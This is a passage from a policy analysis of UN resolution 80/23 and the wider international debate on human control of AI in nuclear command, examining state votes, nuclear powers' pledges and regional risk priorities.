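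As with Pelindaba, the nuclear powers have promised not to use nuclear weapons against members, but some have added reservations about when the promise applies. Brazil told the First Committee in 2025 that such reservations undermine the purpose of the zones, according to the United Nations transcript.

*Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) presents the Treaty of Tlatelolco, drafted in Mexico City nearly sixty years ago, as the answer to one of the world's most dangerous security problems. The treaty is a good precedent for states without nuclear weapons writing rules that nuclear powers later accept in part. It is less useful as a model for nuclear command, because it keeps nuclear weapons out of a region that never had its own, while rules on command would have to change how nuclear powers run their existing arsenals.

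Most of the region has also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. It bans possessing nuclear weapons, using them or threatening to use them, even in retaliation. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Cuba told the First Committee that each new member helps strip the weapons of legitimacy, according to the United Nations record.

This is why the phrase "responsible AI" is contentious when applied to nuclear weapons. Many of these governments believe there is no responsible way to use a nuclear weapon, and so no responsible way for AI to help. Afina reports that some states in the region feared that the reference to nuclear weapons in the 2024 REAIM summit document could legitimise the weapons' existence. Some representatives from other regions saw the subject as "low hanging fruit", on which an informal forum could make progress by encouraging dialogue and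 regional trust-building measures.

The summit document called for human control over actions critical to "sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons, without prejudice to the goal of a world free of them. The word "sovereign" is awkward for a government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unlawful, because it suggests that a state is entitled to make that decision.

### Where resolution 80/23 came from

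In July 2025 Mexico began consultations on a UN text about AI in nuclear command. It submitted the draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six are members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Two of them have experienced the effects of nuclear tests, by the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan and by Britain and the United States on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

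The United Nations' listing for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) names ten additional sponsors:

- Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Honduras
- Equatorial Guinea
- Indonesia
- Ireland

Nine of the 16 sponsors are from Latin America and the Caribbean, and only one is African. However, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists Argentina and Burundi among the eight states that voted against the draft in the First Committee. Burundi also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, so its vote was probably not only about nuclear command.

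The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) expresses two main concerns. One is that AI could reduce human control, distort the information people use to make decisions and leave them less time to act, particularly when they are deciding whether to launch. The other is that AI systems can malfunction, be exploited by intruders or produce "hallucinations", which are false outputs that look credible. The Assembly warns that either problem could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

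The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this control and explaining how they put it into practice. The policies should also say that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and measures to build confidence, for example at meetings of treaty members and in regional forums.
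4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next annual session.

The demand in the first paragraph covers whole command systems, including sensors and communications as well as the final order. But the Assembly does not define "human control", so it is unclear whether a person merely approving the software's advice would count. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it did not take account of what is special about human control of nuclear weapons.

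The request for published policies would make governments' promises easier to compare. But "nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the request does not apply to them. Naming them would have caused another problem, because many governments refuse to recognise any more nuclear powers. States may also withhold information from other governments for national security reasons, and the Assembly provides no way to check whether published policies are accurate.

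General Assembly resolutions like this one are not legally binding, even when they use the word "demands". Mexico also assured governments that the text would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism. Those limits probably made the resolution easier to support, but they left nobody responsible for following up.

### Does a demand for human control accept nuclear weapons?

An opponent of nuclear weapons might object that asking for human control implies that a nuclear strike is acceptable if a human orders it. Two states made similar objections in 2025 to another resolution, Japan's text on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. New Zealand complained that the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" suggests that nuclear rhetoric can be responsible, and Equatorial Guinea said that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable. Both states still supported Mexico's text, and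 Equatorial Guinea was one of its sponsors.

The drafters tried to prevent this reading. They used the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in two pages and wrote that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. In the resolution, the Assembly only takes note of the British and French commitment to human control of "sovereign decisions", and its own demand omits the word "sovereign". Zimbabwe made the same distinction in explaining its vote, saying it supported the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons.

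Even with careful wording, there is a worry that nuclear powers will make a promise about AI that demands little of them and present it as progress on disarmament. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that much of the text's ambition on disarmament had been lost in negotiations, and that the nuclear powers had still rejected it. The concessions may have won over other states, though. Switzerland said it voted for the resolution partly because Mexico had made it more focused and balanced. ORF still sees the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

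Governments often regulate conduct that they would like to end. Protecting prisoners under international humanitarian law, for example, does not imply approval of the war in which they were captured. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones likewise ask nuclear powers for promises about how they will use weapons that the members want abolished. If accepting those promises did not legitimise the arsenals, it is hard to see why accepting a promise of human control would.

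The members of the prohibition treaty seem to have reached the same conclusion. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference, the 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, Lederer reports. These governments are the most committed to abolition, and they evidently did not think the demand weakened that commitment. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

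The objection would become stronger if nuclear powers started to cite human control as a reason to keep their weapons, or if talks about safe AI replaced disarmament talks. It would also become stronger if published policies described a well-supervised arsenal as "responsible", as Latin American governments feared. It would be weaker if the policies promised human control and listed steps towards smaller arsenals, because they would then be hard to read as a defence of nuclear weapons.

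## How do the nuclear powers and their allies rank the risks?

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty seldom say which danger of military AI they consider the worst. In UN debates in late 2025, they said more about one another's arsenals and the danger of bad rules than about ways AI could fail. Yet the United States, China, Britain and France have all promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, so they evidently take at least one AI risk seriously. None of the five voted for resolution 80/23, which demands such control.

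### What the promises of human control cover

The promises sound alike but differ in scope. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the narrowest one in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Taken literally, this covers only the decision, so a president could keep the promise while acting on a warning that software had produced and no officer had checked.

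Britain and France promise human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise covers the information leaders receive and the sending of their orders, as well as the decision itself. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly attributes this wider policy only to Britain and France, and cites the United States just for its statement with China. But the United States made the wider promise too, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October on behalf of all three countries, repeats the promise, so the Trump administration had kept it.

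The table applies the promises, and the resolution's demand, to a suspected missile attack.

| Step | US–China statement | US, British and French policy | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software classifies a signal as a missile | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| Software summarises the evidence for the leader | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| The leader decides | Covered | Covered | Covered |
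| A network carries the order to the forces | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |

Each government decides for itself which actions are critical. Warning software discards most signals before anyone sees them. If one of those signals came from a real missile, discarding it would be a critical action taken without human involvement. The three governments presumably mean that people will check the software's results later, but their promise doesn't specify at what point.

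Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy also commits it to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. This commitment is stricter than one to human control alone, which would still be met if an officer approved a launch without the prime minister's authority.

All these promises are policies that a government can change, and outsiders cannot check whether it follows them. The United States put the wider promise into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the version that other governments endorsed that November.

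The General Assembly resolution cites no promise from Russia to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans, and Russia offered none when it explained its vote. China did not repeat its 2024 promise in its explanation, though it said it had always kept its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. India and Pakistan said that humans should decide on nuclear use, but abstained. ORF counts these "uneven commitments" among the resolution's limits.

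### Why none of the five supported resolution 80/23

The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, saying it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. Their objection has some merit, because the General Assembly mentions that AI could help verify disarmament and wants AI related to nuclear weapons to help reduce risks, but does not mention that AI might filter out false alarms or give leaders more time to decide.

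But other governments made the same complaint and still voted in favour. Australia called for more balance in the text and said it would support any constructive role for AI in reducing nuclear risk, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland also wanted more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war. The lack of a paragraph on benefits is a reason to ask for a better text, and perhaps to abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why the three governments voted against a demand they already largely meet.

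Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible because the resolution goes further than their own policies. It covers the whole command system, without the word "critical", and asks them to publish how they put human control into practice. A government that later wanted to automate part of its communications would have to explain how this fit the resolution.

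The Trump administration rejects any UN control over AI, which may be a simpler explanation for the American vote. It does not explain the votes of Britain and France, which, unlike the United States and Russia, did not vote against the wider resolution on military AI.

Russia gave three reasons in the United Nations debate on 30 October 2025:

- States should not separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability.
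- The subject is extremely sensitive, so the discussion should take place "primarily" among states with nuclear weapons.
- A resolution is premature because states have not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

Mennesson and Harjani summarise Russia's position as wanting the nuclear powers to discuss the matter first, which would let other states join later. But "primarily" could also mean that the discussion belongs mainly to the nuclear powers, in which case other states might never have much of a say.

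Russia's objection about definitions is the best of the three. Switzerland and India also thought important concepts needed more work, and two governments could both promise "human control" while meaning different things. However, the resolution asks states to develop common understandings, which is how they normally agree on definitions. The objection is a good reason not to write a binding treaty yet, but a weak one for refusing to discuss the terms at the UN.

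China abstained for reasons that only partly matched those of the others. It told the committee that the draft had "commendable elements" but put too much emphasis on the risks, which resembles the Western complaint. It also said the draft touched on sensitive matters and neglected the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states, which is closer to Russia's position. According to the United Nations transcript, China also abstained in separate votes on two paragraphs, one about technical faults in AI and one that put the subject on the next year's agenda. It therefore had doubts about continuing the discussion too, and might not have voted for the draft even if the passages on risk had been rewritten.

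The paragraph on technical faults troubled other states too, and only 94 voted to keep it. Switzerland abstained because the paragraph seemed to confuse general computer problems, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI. Switzerland also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The criticism of "directly" is fair, because an error would normally have to mislead a person first. But the paragraph also mentions misleading outputs and understandings, which is how an error would do that.

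Mexico, the main sponsor, had to make its case before the vote because UN rules do not let sponsors explain their votes on their own texts. It argued that governments had frequently raised the concern in disarmament forums, and that its consultations had produced constructive dialogue of a kind generally absent from the committee. It said that failing to begin work would create greater risks and could lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the resolution was premature, because armed forces may install the systems before the discussion starts if states wait for agreed definitions. It does not answer the complaint about benefits, which Mexico could have met by adding a sentence or two. That addition probably would not have changed any nuclear power's vote, since Mexico's earlier concessions had not.

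### The dangers they name and leave out

The five powers' statements to the same committee in October and November 2025 give some idea of their wider priorities.

| Power | Main dangers it named |
|---|---|
| United States | China's nuclear build-up; Russia's new nuclear weapons; UN control of AI; less innovation |
| Britain and France | An opaque nuclear build-up by one power; nuclear threats by another (in the joint statement with the United States) |
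| Russia | Discussing AI apart from strategic stability; promises without agreed definitions |
| China | Military AI in general; militarisation and rival blocs in cyberspace |

None of the five governments' explanations of their votes on AI describes a specific way an AI system might fail or mentions armed groups or harm to civilians. These omissions are weak evidence of indifference, because an explanation of vote may last only five minutes and responds to a particular text. A government may also leave out a danger it believes it has under control. The United States' *Explanation of vote after the vote* calls the country the "gold standard" for the use of AI and says its military was the first to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI.

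The United States was much more specific about its rivals. According to the United Nations transcript, it accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. It also said Russia had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, an underwater nuclear-powered weapon, while the committee was meeting. On AI, its main fear was that the UN would set up centralised control of the technology and American forces.

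Russia's emphasis on strategic stability may partly avoid the subject, but it also points to a different risk. In Russian usage, the term normally covers missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as well as nuclear arsenals. AI that helped the United States shoot down Russian missiles, or find them before launch, could worry Russia more than faulty software in its own command system. Pakistan made a similar objection to the resolution's narrow scope. Unlike Pakistan, Russia did not describe the AI it feared, so this reading is partly a guess.

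The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on governing AI in November 2026, which leaves out military uses. Russia was also holding up UN talks on autonomous weapons that month, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). This suggests that Russia wants either to keep the rules on military AI in a few forums where it has more influence or to avoid new rules altogether.

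China talks more about how other powers might use technology against it. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) warned of militarisation and bloc confrontation, and said that one country was using cybersecurity to suppress others. That part of the speech was about cyberspace, but China had made a similar argument about AI in a 2021 position paper, when it asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. At the A Coruña summit, where it did not sign the declaration, China promoted what it calls "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

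### Do they fear falling behind as much as accidents?

Many observers assume that governments fear losing an AI race at least as much as they fear AI accidents. Iran, for example, told the committee that certain states put technological advantage above collective security. But Iran is not neutral, and a vote against a resolution is not enough evidence for the claim.

The "prisoner's dilemma" that the Dutch defence minister described at A Coruña shows how such a fear could work. Suppose two rivals can either test a new AI system fully or field it early. A state loses 2 units to accidents if it tests fully and 6 if it fields the system early. If only one state fields early, it gains a military lead worth 10 units, and its rival loses 10. The table shows the first state's total loss.

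| First state's choice | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 2 | 12 |
| Field early | −4 (a gain) | 6 |

The first state does better by fielding early, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both field early and lose 6 each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had tested fully. If the lead were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would lose less by testing fully, whether its rival tested fully (2 instead of 3) or fielded early (5 instead of 6). In this example, a government should field early only if the lead is worth more than 4, the extra loss from accidents.

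The United States provides the best evidence that a government makes this kind of trade. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The phrase probably refers to AI that does not reliably do what people intend, though it could also mean poor coordination within the Pentagon. On the first reading, the Pentagon considers falling behind a greater risk than some accidents. The Arms Control Association also links the American votes in the committee to President Donald Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. The United States had supported an earlier version of the wider resolution in 2024, under Biden, so the change of government seems to have mattered more than any new information about the technology.

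There is less evidence for the others. China's request that nobody seek absolute advantage suggests that it fears an American lead, but China presents the pursuit of such an advantage as a danger to stability and does not compare it with accidents. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for much faster adoption of AI and drones, which shows that Britain wants to keep up but not how many accidents it would accept to do so. The French and Russian statements to the committee do not settle the question.

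The promises of human control are evidence against the claim as it applies to nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France limited their own use of AI in nuclear decisions without requiring Russia to do the same. This is partly because a state that can retaliate after an attack gains little from letting a machine decide faster, and an accident could destroy it. A government can therefore rush to field AI for conventional targeting while keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch.

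### Europe's demand for AI and the views of allies

At the European and North American consultations, Afina recorded rapidly growing demand for military AI, driven by the war in Ukraine. Some states wanted binding rules, while others worried that regulation would hamper innovation. Afina does not say how many were on each side.

The war in Ukraine supports arguments for both speed and caution in adopting military AI. Ukraine has used AI-guided drones to get past Russian jamming, so a government that expects Russia to attack it next may think that a delay in getting such drones endangers its own people. Others can point out that a rushed system might hit civilians, or that the technology will outlast the war and spread.

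Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* mentions withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties as part of the background to the committee's 2025 debate on AI. The five states' reasons for leaving the mine treaty may not apply to military AI, which is a different technology. But a government that gave up a ban to strengthen its border would probably be reluctant to accept a new one on weapons it thinks it needs there.

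Austria, which is outside NATO, wants binding rules. It has led General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and was an original sponsor of resolution 80/23. In its letter to the Secretary-General, it also raised the misuse of language models. Switzerland, also outside NATO, is more cautious. It called the concerns behind resolution 80/23 "legitimate and important" but wanted clearer concepts and a more concrete plan for follow-up work. Both countries take the nuclear danger seriously and differ mainly on what a useful rule would look like.

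America's allies have an additional reason for caution. They rely on its nuclear weapons for protection, so an ally that accepted criticism of this arrangement would be questioning its own defence policy. In 2025 another resolution on disarmament described extended deterrence as "hastening nuclear decision-making". The United States, Britain and France replied that this did not reflect reality and that such arrangements had helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

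Even so, allies differed on resolution 80/23. Japan said the subject was important and praised Mexico's revisions, but abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Australia had a similar concern but voted in favour. It thought the resolution sent an important signal about human control and about openness in nuclear policy, though it urged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear powers, which would have to carry out any new measures. Japan may be more careful about anything that could weaken American protection because it has nuclear-armed rivals nearby, but it did not give this as a reason, and Australia relies on the same protection.

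## Is region what explains the differences?

Region explains some of the differences, but often because it correlates with other factors. Neighbouring states tend to fight similar enemies, buy from the same suppliers and join the same treaties, and any of these may produce a pattern that looks regional. The pattern may also come from how many specialists a government has, or from who was invited to a meeting.

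We can separate region from these other explanations by comparing states in the same region that differ in some other way, such as their alliances, and states in different regions that are alike in that way. This requires knowing how individual states differ, but Afina's reports on the consultations mostly don't name them. The best test case is therefore the UN General Assembly's vote on resolution 80/23, which demands human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and only 22 of the 193 members did not vote.

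### The vote by region

The table sorts the votes by UN regional group. The Western group includes Israel and Türkiye, and the United States is counted with it.

| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 46 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 37 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 9 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

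Region looks very important here. In Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, 71 of the 74 states that voted supported the resolution, while in Eastern Europe only one of 21 did.

### The vote by nuclear status

The next table groups the same votes by whether a state has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's. The allies are the 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons, plus Japan, South Korea and Australia. Belarus has a separate row because it hosts Russian nuclear weapons.

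| Nuclear status | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Relies on American or NATO nuclear protection | 1 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Belarus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All other states | 117 | 3 | 9 | 22 |

Nuclear status predicts the vote better than region does. Guessing that every voting state supported the resolution would be wrong for 53 states. Guessing that each state voted as most of its region did would be wrong for 23, and guessing that it voted as most states with the same nuclear status did would be wrong for 13.

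The main divide in the vote was between states that rely on nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, and states that do not. ORF describes it as a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which is slightly misleading because only nine of the 53 states that voted against or abstained have nuclear weapons.

### Does region still matter?

Some regions contain many more allies of nuclear powers than others, so the fairest test is to leave out the nuclear powers, their allies and Belarus, and see whether the remaining states still vote by region.

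| Regional group | For | Against or abstained | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 46 | 2 | 96% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Asia-Pacific | 37 | 4 | 90% |
| Western Europe and others | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Most of the regional gap disappears when nuclear allies are counted separately. Western states outside the alliances supported the resolution about as strongly as Asian and Pacific states, and nearly as strongly as African states. Among the Western group's 16 nuclear allies, only Australia voted in favour.

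The European Union provides a similar comparison, because its members coordinate much of their foreign policy. France voted against the resolution, and the other 22 EU members in NATO abstained. Of the four members outside NATO, Austria and Malta were among the six states that proposed the resolution, and Ireland voted for it. NATO membership evidently mattered more than sharing a continent and a regional organisation.

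Eastern Europe is the exception, but excluding the nuclear powers, allies and Belarus leaves only five states there. Some governments in the region hope to join NATO or depend on its members for support against Russia, so they may vote as allies do. The states may instead share a regional outlook unrelated to NATO, but five votes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Another, smaller regional effect is that no state in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean abstained. Nine of the 129 voting states in the table did, and if those abstentions had fallen at random, the chance of none coming from these regions would be only about one in 3,000. States often consult their neighbours before voting, which is probably part of the explanation. But Africa and Latin America are also covered by nuclear-weapon-free zones, so this vote cannot show whether the effect comes from regional diplomacy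 or from a legal commitment that both regions share.

### Was the vote about AI or nuclear weapons?

States that abstained on resolution 80/23 did not necessarily oppose UN work on military AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the three REAIM summits, all abstained. The Assembly voted on several related texts the same day, so we can compare how states reacted to AI and to nuclear weapons. The vote totals come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

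| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| A convention against using nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Resolution 80/23 received about as many votes as the nuclear resolutions and almost 50 fewer than the other two AI resolutions. None of the 31 NATO allies that abstained on it opposed or abstained on the general resolution on military AI. All 31 had taken part in the vote on 80/23 at the same meeting, so nearly all of them presumably voted for the general resolution. Only two of them, Poland and Türkiye, abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons. NATO members therefore seem to differ from most of the world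 mainly on nuclear weapons.

Individual states may have voted differently on texts with similar vote totals. India, for example, is the main sponsor of the texts on a convention and on reducing nuclear danger, but it abstained on 80/23. Nine states voted against 80/23, compared with 45 or more against the other nuclear texts, which suggests that many allies found a demand for human control easier to tolerate than criticism of nuclear deterrence.

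Support for resolution 80/23 also went beyond the states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, 95 states had signed the prohibition treaty by October 2025. Even if all 95 voted for the resolution, at least 23 other states that supported it had not signed the treaty.

### The states that do not fit

Australia was the only nuclear ally to vote in favour. It is also the only one of the 32 allies in a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which the 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga established in the South Pacific. Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and could be counted as a Russian nuclear ally, yet it sponsored the resolution. It is also in a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in Central Asia. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a legal commitment against nuclear weapons can outweigh an alliance. Zone membership isn't necessary for support, though, since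 Austria, Ireland and Switzerland voted in favour without it.

Neither region nor nuclear status explains why Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the resolution. They have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally's protection, and most of their neighbours supported it.

Argentina's vote fits the foreign policy of President Javier Milei, who has moved the country closer to the United States and Israel since taking office in December 2023. On the same day, these three states cast the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. But Argentina abstained on the other two AI resolutions, both of which the United States opposed.

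Burundi opposed all three AI resolutions, as did Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Burundi therefore probably objected to something broader than the wording on nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Burundi for either of the other two votes. Opposition to nuclear disarmament is an unlikely motive, since its 2009 ratification of the treaty creating Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone brought the zone into force.

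The Central African Republic is the hardest case to explain. It was not among the eight states that Reaching Critical Will names as voting against the draft in committee a few weeks earlier. Its government relies on Russian fighters for its security, which might explain why it voted with Russia. However, it did not vote against or abstain on the other two AI resolutions, both of which Russia opposed. The vote could also have been a mistake, since delegates sometimes press the wrong button.

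In all three cases, the government in power may matter more than the country's lasting characteristics. The United States is a clearer example, because it turned against the resolution on military AI in general after a change of president, although its region, nuclear weapons and alliances had not changed.

### A vote is not a ranking

African states backed resolution 80/23 by 46 votes to 2, although in 2024 some of them had called AI in nuclear command less relevant to their region. These positions are compatible because a state can vote for a resolution without having to choose between dangers.

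Suppose two governments score dangers from 0 to 10. One gives armed groups a 9 and AI in nuclear command a 2, while the other does the reverse. Because voting yes is so easy, each does so on any danger it scores above 1. Both support resolution 80/23 and would also support one on armed groups, so their voting records are identical even though they rank the two dangers in opposite order.

A "no" vote or an abstention is not a much better guide to how a state ranks risks. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) compares the resolution with a statement India made in the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 and finds that both put human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions. Yet India abstained, so its vote alone understates how much it agrees with the resolution.

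Actions that take money or experts' time are better evidence of priorities, because a government that spends them on one issue has less left for others. Writing to the Secretary-General about military AI takes much more work than voting. The table compares the share of each region's states that replied by the 2025 deadline with the share that voted on resolution 80/23, whichever way they voted.

| Regional group | Sent a letter in time | Voted on 80/23 |
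|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2% | 89% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15% | 79% |
| Asia-Pacific | 15% | 87% |
| Eastern Europe | 17% | 91% |
| Western Europe and others | 45% | 100% |

The gap between Africa and the Western group is 11 percentage points for voting and 43 for letters. A shortage of specialists probably explains much of the gap in letters, so even actions that take a lot of effort have to be judged against a state's capacity. A letter from a ministry with two specialists may show a stronger commitment than one from a ministry with 50.

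### Have votes changed since 2025?

The Assembly was due to return to the subject in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether states have voted on a successor to resolution 80/23, so the 2025 roll-call remains the best record of where they stand.

The vote on Japan's annual nuclear disarmament resolution hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although the war on Iran took place in between. The resolution passed by 147 votes to 5 in 2025, with 26 abstentions. On 3 December 2026, according to Japan's foreign ministry, it passed by 148 to 6, with 23 abstentions. This suggests that a second vote on AI in nuclear command would also look much like the first, although a new text could change that.

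Mexico was still making its case in late November 2026, when Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at its UN mission, warned a forum in New York that governments would have to keep track of how complex AI systems behave as well as interpret their rivals' intentions. He also acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately, Karim reports.

A successor to resolution 80/23 that gave more space to such benefits would help test why allies abstained. If Japan, which had asked for more balance, voted in favour, its objection to the wording was probably sincere. If it and the other allies abstained again, their reliance on American nuclear weapons would seem the better explanation. Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has at least created an important platform for further talks. A record of several votes would show which states can be persuaded.

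### Explaining the other priorities

The vote is only about nuclear command, so it doesn't show why some governments worry more about armed groups or civilians. The evidence on those priorities is much weaker. The consultations covered only five regions, and with at least six possible explanations, several will fit by chance.

States probably stress armed groups mainly because of the kind of conflict they face. African states, Latin American states and the states that met in Istanbul in 2024 are in different regions, but many of them fight armed groups or powerful gangs, and all three meetings emphasised the danger. If region were the main cause, they would have less reason to agree. This explanation is not enough on its own, because Pakistan fights militants at home and still put nuclear weapons first.

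Whether a state builds or buys AI helps explain what it wants from rules. Buyers worry that foreign systems will fail in local conditions and that export controls will shut them out. Producers have more to lose from limits on the weapons they sell. The vote on autonomous weapons partly fits this pattern. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the resolution, and China, Iran and Türkiye abstained. All six are major producers of military drones. But Ukraine, Britain and France also make them, and none of the three opposed the resolution or abstained. Burundi opposed it without having a significant arms industry.

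Administrative capacity helps explain why some states stay silent more than it explains which risks states put first. All 22 states that missed the vote on resolution 80/23 were outside the Western group. Some have UN missions too small to send someone to every meeting, and the UN can suspend the vote of a member that falls far behind on its dues. Others may have stayed away to avoid offending a partner. A lack of specialists can also make a government worry more about systems it cannot test, but it doesn't determine whether that government fears insurgents or a nuclear war.

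Legal tradition mostly affects how governments respond to a danger, as the different legal approaches to armed groups show. It probably has more influence on concern for civilians, because governments used to thinking about human rights will count surveillance and wrongful arrests as harms. But Latin America's legal tradition developed partly in response to abuses by the region's own security forces, so it is hard to tell whether the tradition or the history of abuse makes governments worry today.

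Some of the differences may reflect only who attended the consultations and what was on the agenda. This could explain the apparent shift between Istanbul and Islamabad, and part of Latin America's emphasis on crime.

### Which explanation fits which risk

| Concern | Explanation that fits best | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Armed and criminal groups | Kind of conflict | Pakistan faces militants but puts nuclear weapons first |
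| Votes on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear status and alliances | The votes may be about nuclear weapons more than AI |
| Ranking nuclear risk first | A nuclear-armed rival nearby | India has two such rivals and did not mention the subject |
| Harm to civilians | Legal tradition | Past abuses may explain both the tradition and the concern |
| Unreliable foreign systems | Buying instead of building | Many buyers also lack specialists |

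The evidence is strongest for the votes on nuclear command, because the states are named and there are enough of them to compare allies with their neighbours. It is weakest for Africa's concern about armed groups. Many African states fight insurgents, buy their technology abroad and have few AI specialists, and nearly all belong to the same regional organisations. Any of these factors could contribute to the ranking, and Afina's summaries cannot separate their effects because they describe whole regions.

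Comparing African governments would help show whether region explains the differences. Mali, Burkina Faso, Botswana and Mauritius are all in the African Union, but only the first two are fighting large insurgencies. If officials from all four independently ranked armed groups as the top risk, region would look more important, though the peaceful states might fear that distant wars will spread. If only Mali and Burkina Faso did, the kind of conflict a state faces would be the better explanation. UNIDIR could make this comparison possible without naming anyone by reporting how many of the states that raised each danger were at war.

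## Do different rankings stand in the way of common rules?

Different rankings have probably done less to prevent common rules on military AI than rivalry between the major powers and their unwillingness to be bound. This partly supports Afina's 2024 argument that regional differences are not harmful in themselves and are sometimes necessary, since rules have to suit local conditions. In Afina's view, these differences need not lead to fragmented rules as long as governments coordinate internationally and understand each other's reasons. Afina conceded, however, that different priorities can cause friction and hinder consensus.

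The argument is hard to test in this form because its supporters could blame any failure on poor coordination. A better test is whether a failed agreement would have succeeded if every government had ranked the risks in the same order.

### Falling support for the summit documents

The share of participating states that endorsed the REAIM documents has fallen with each summit.

| Summit | States taking part | Endorsements | United States | China |
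|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Over 70 | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Over 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

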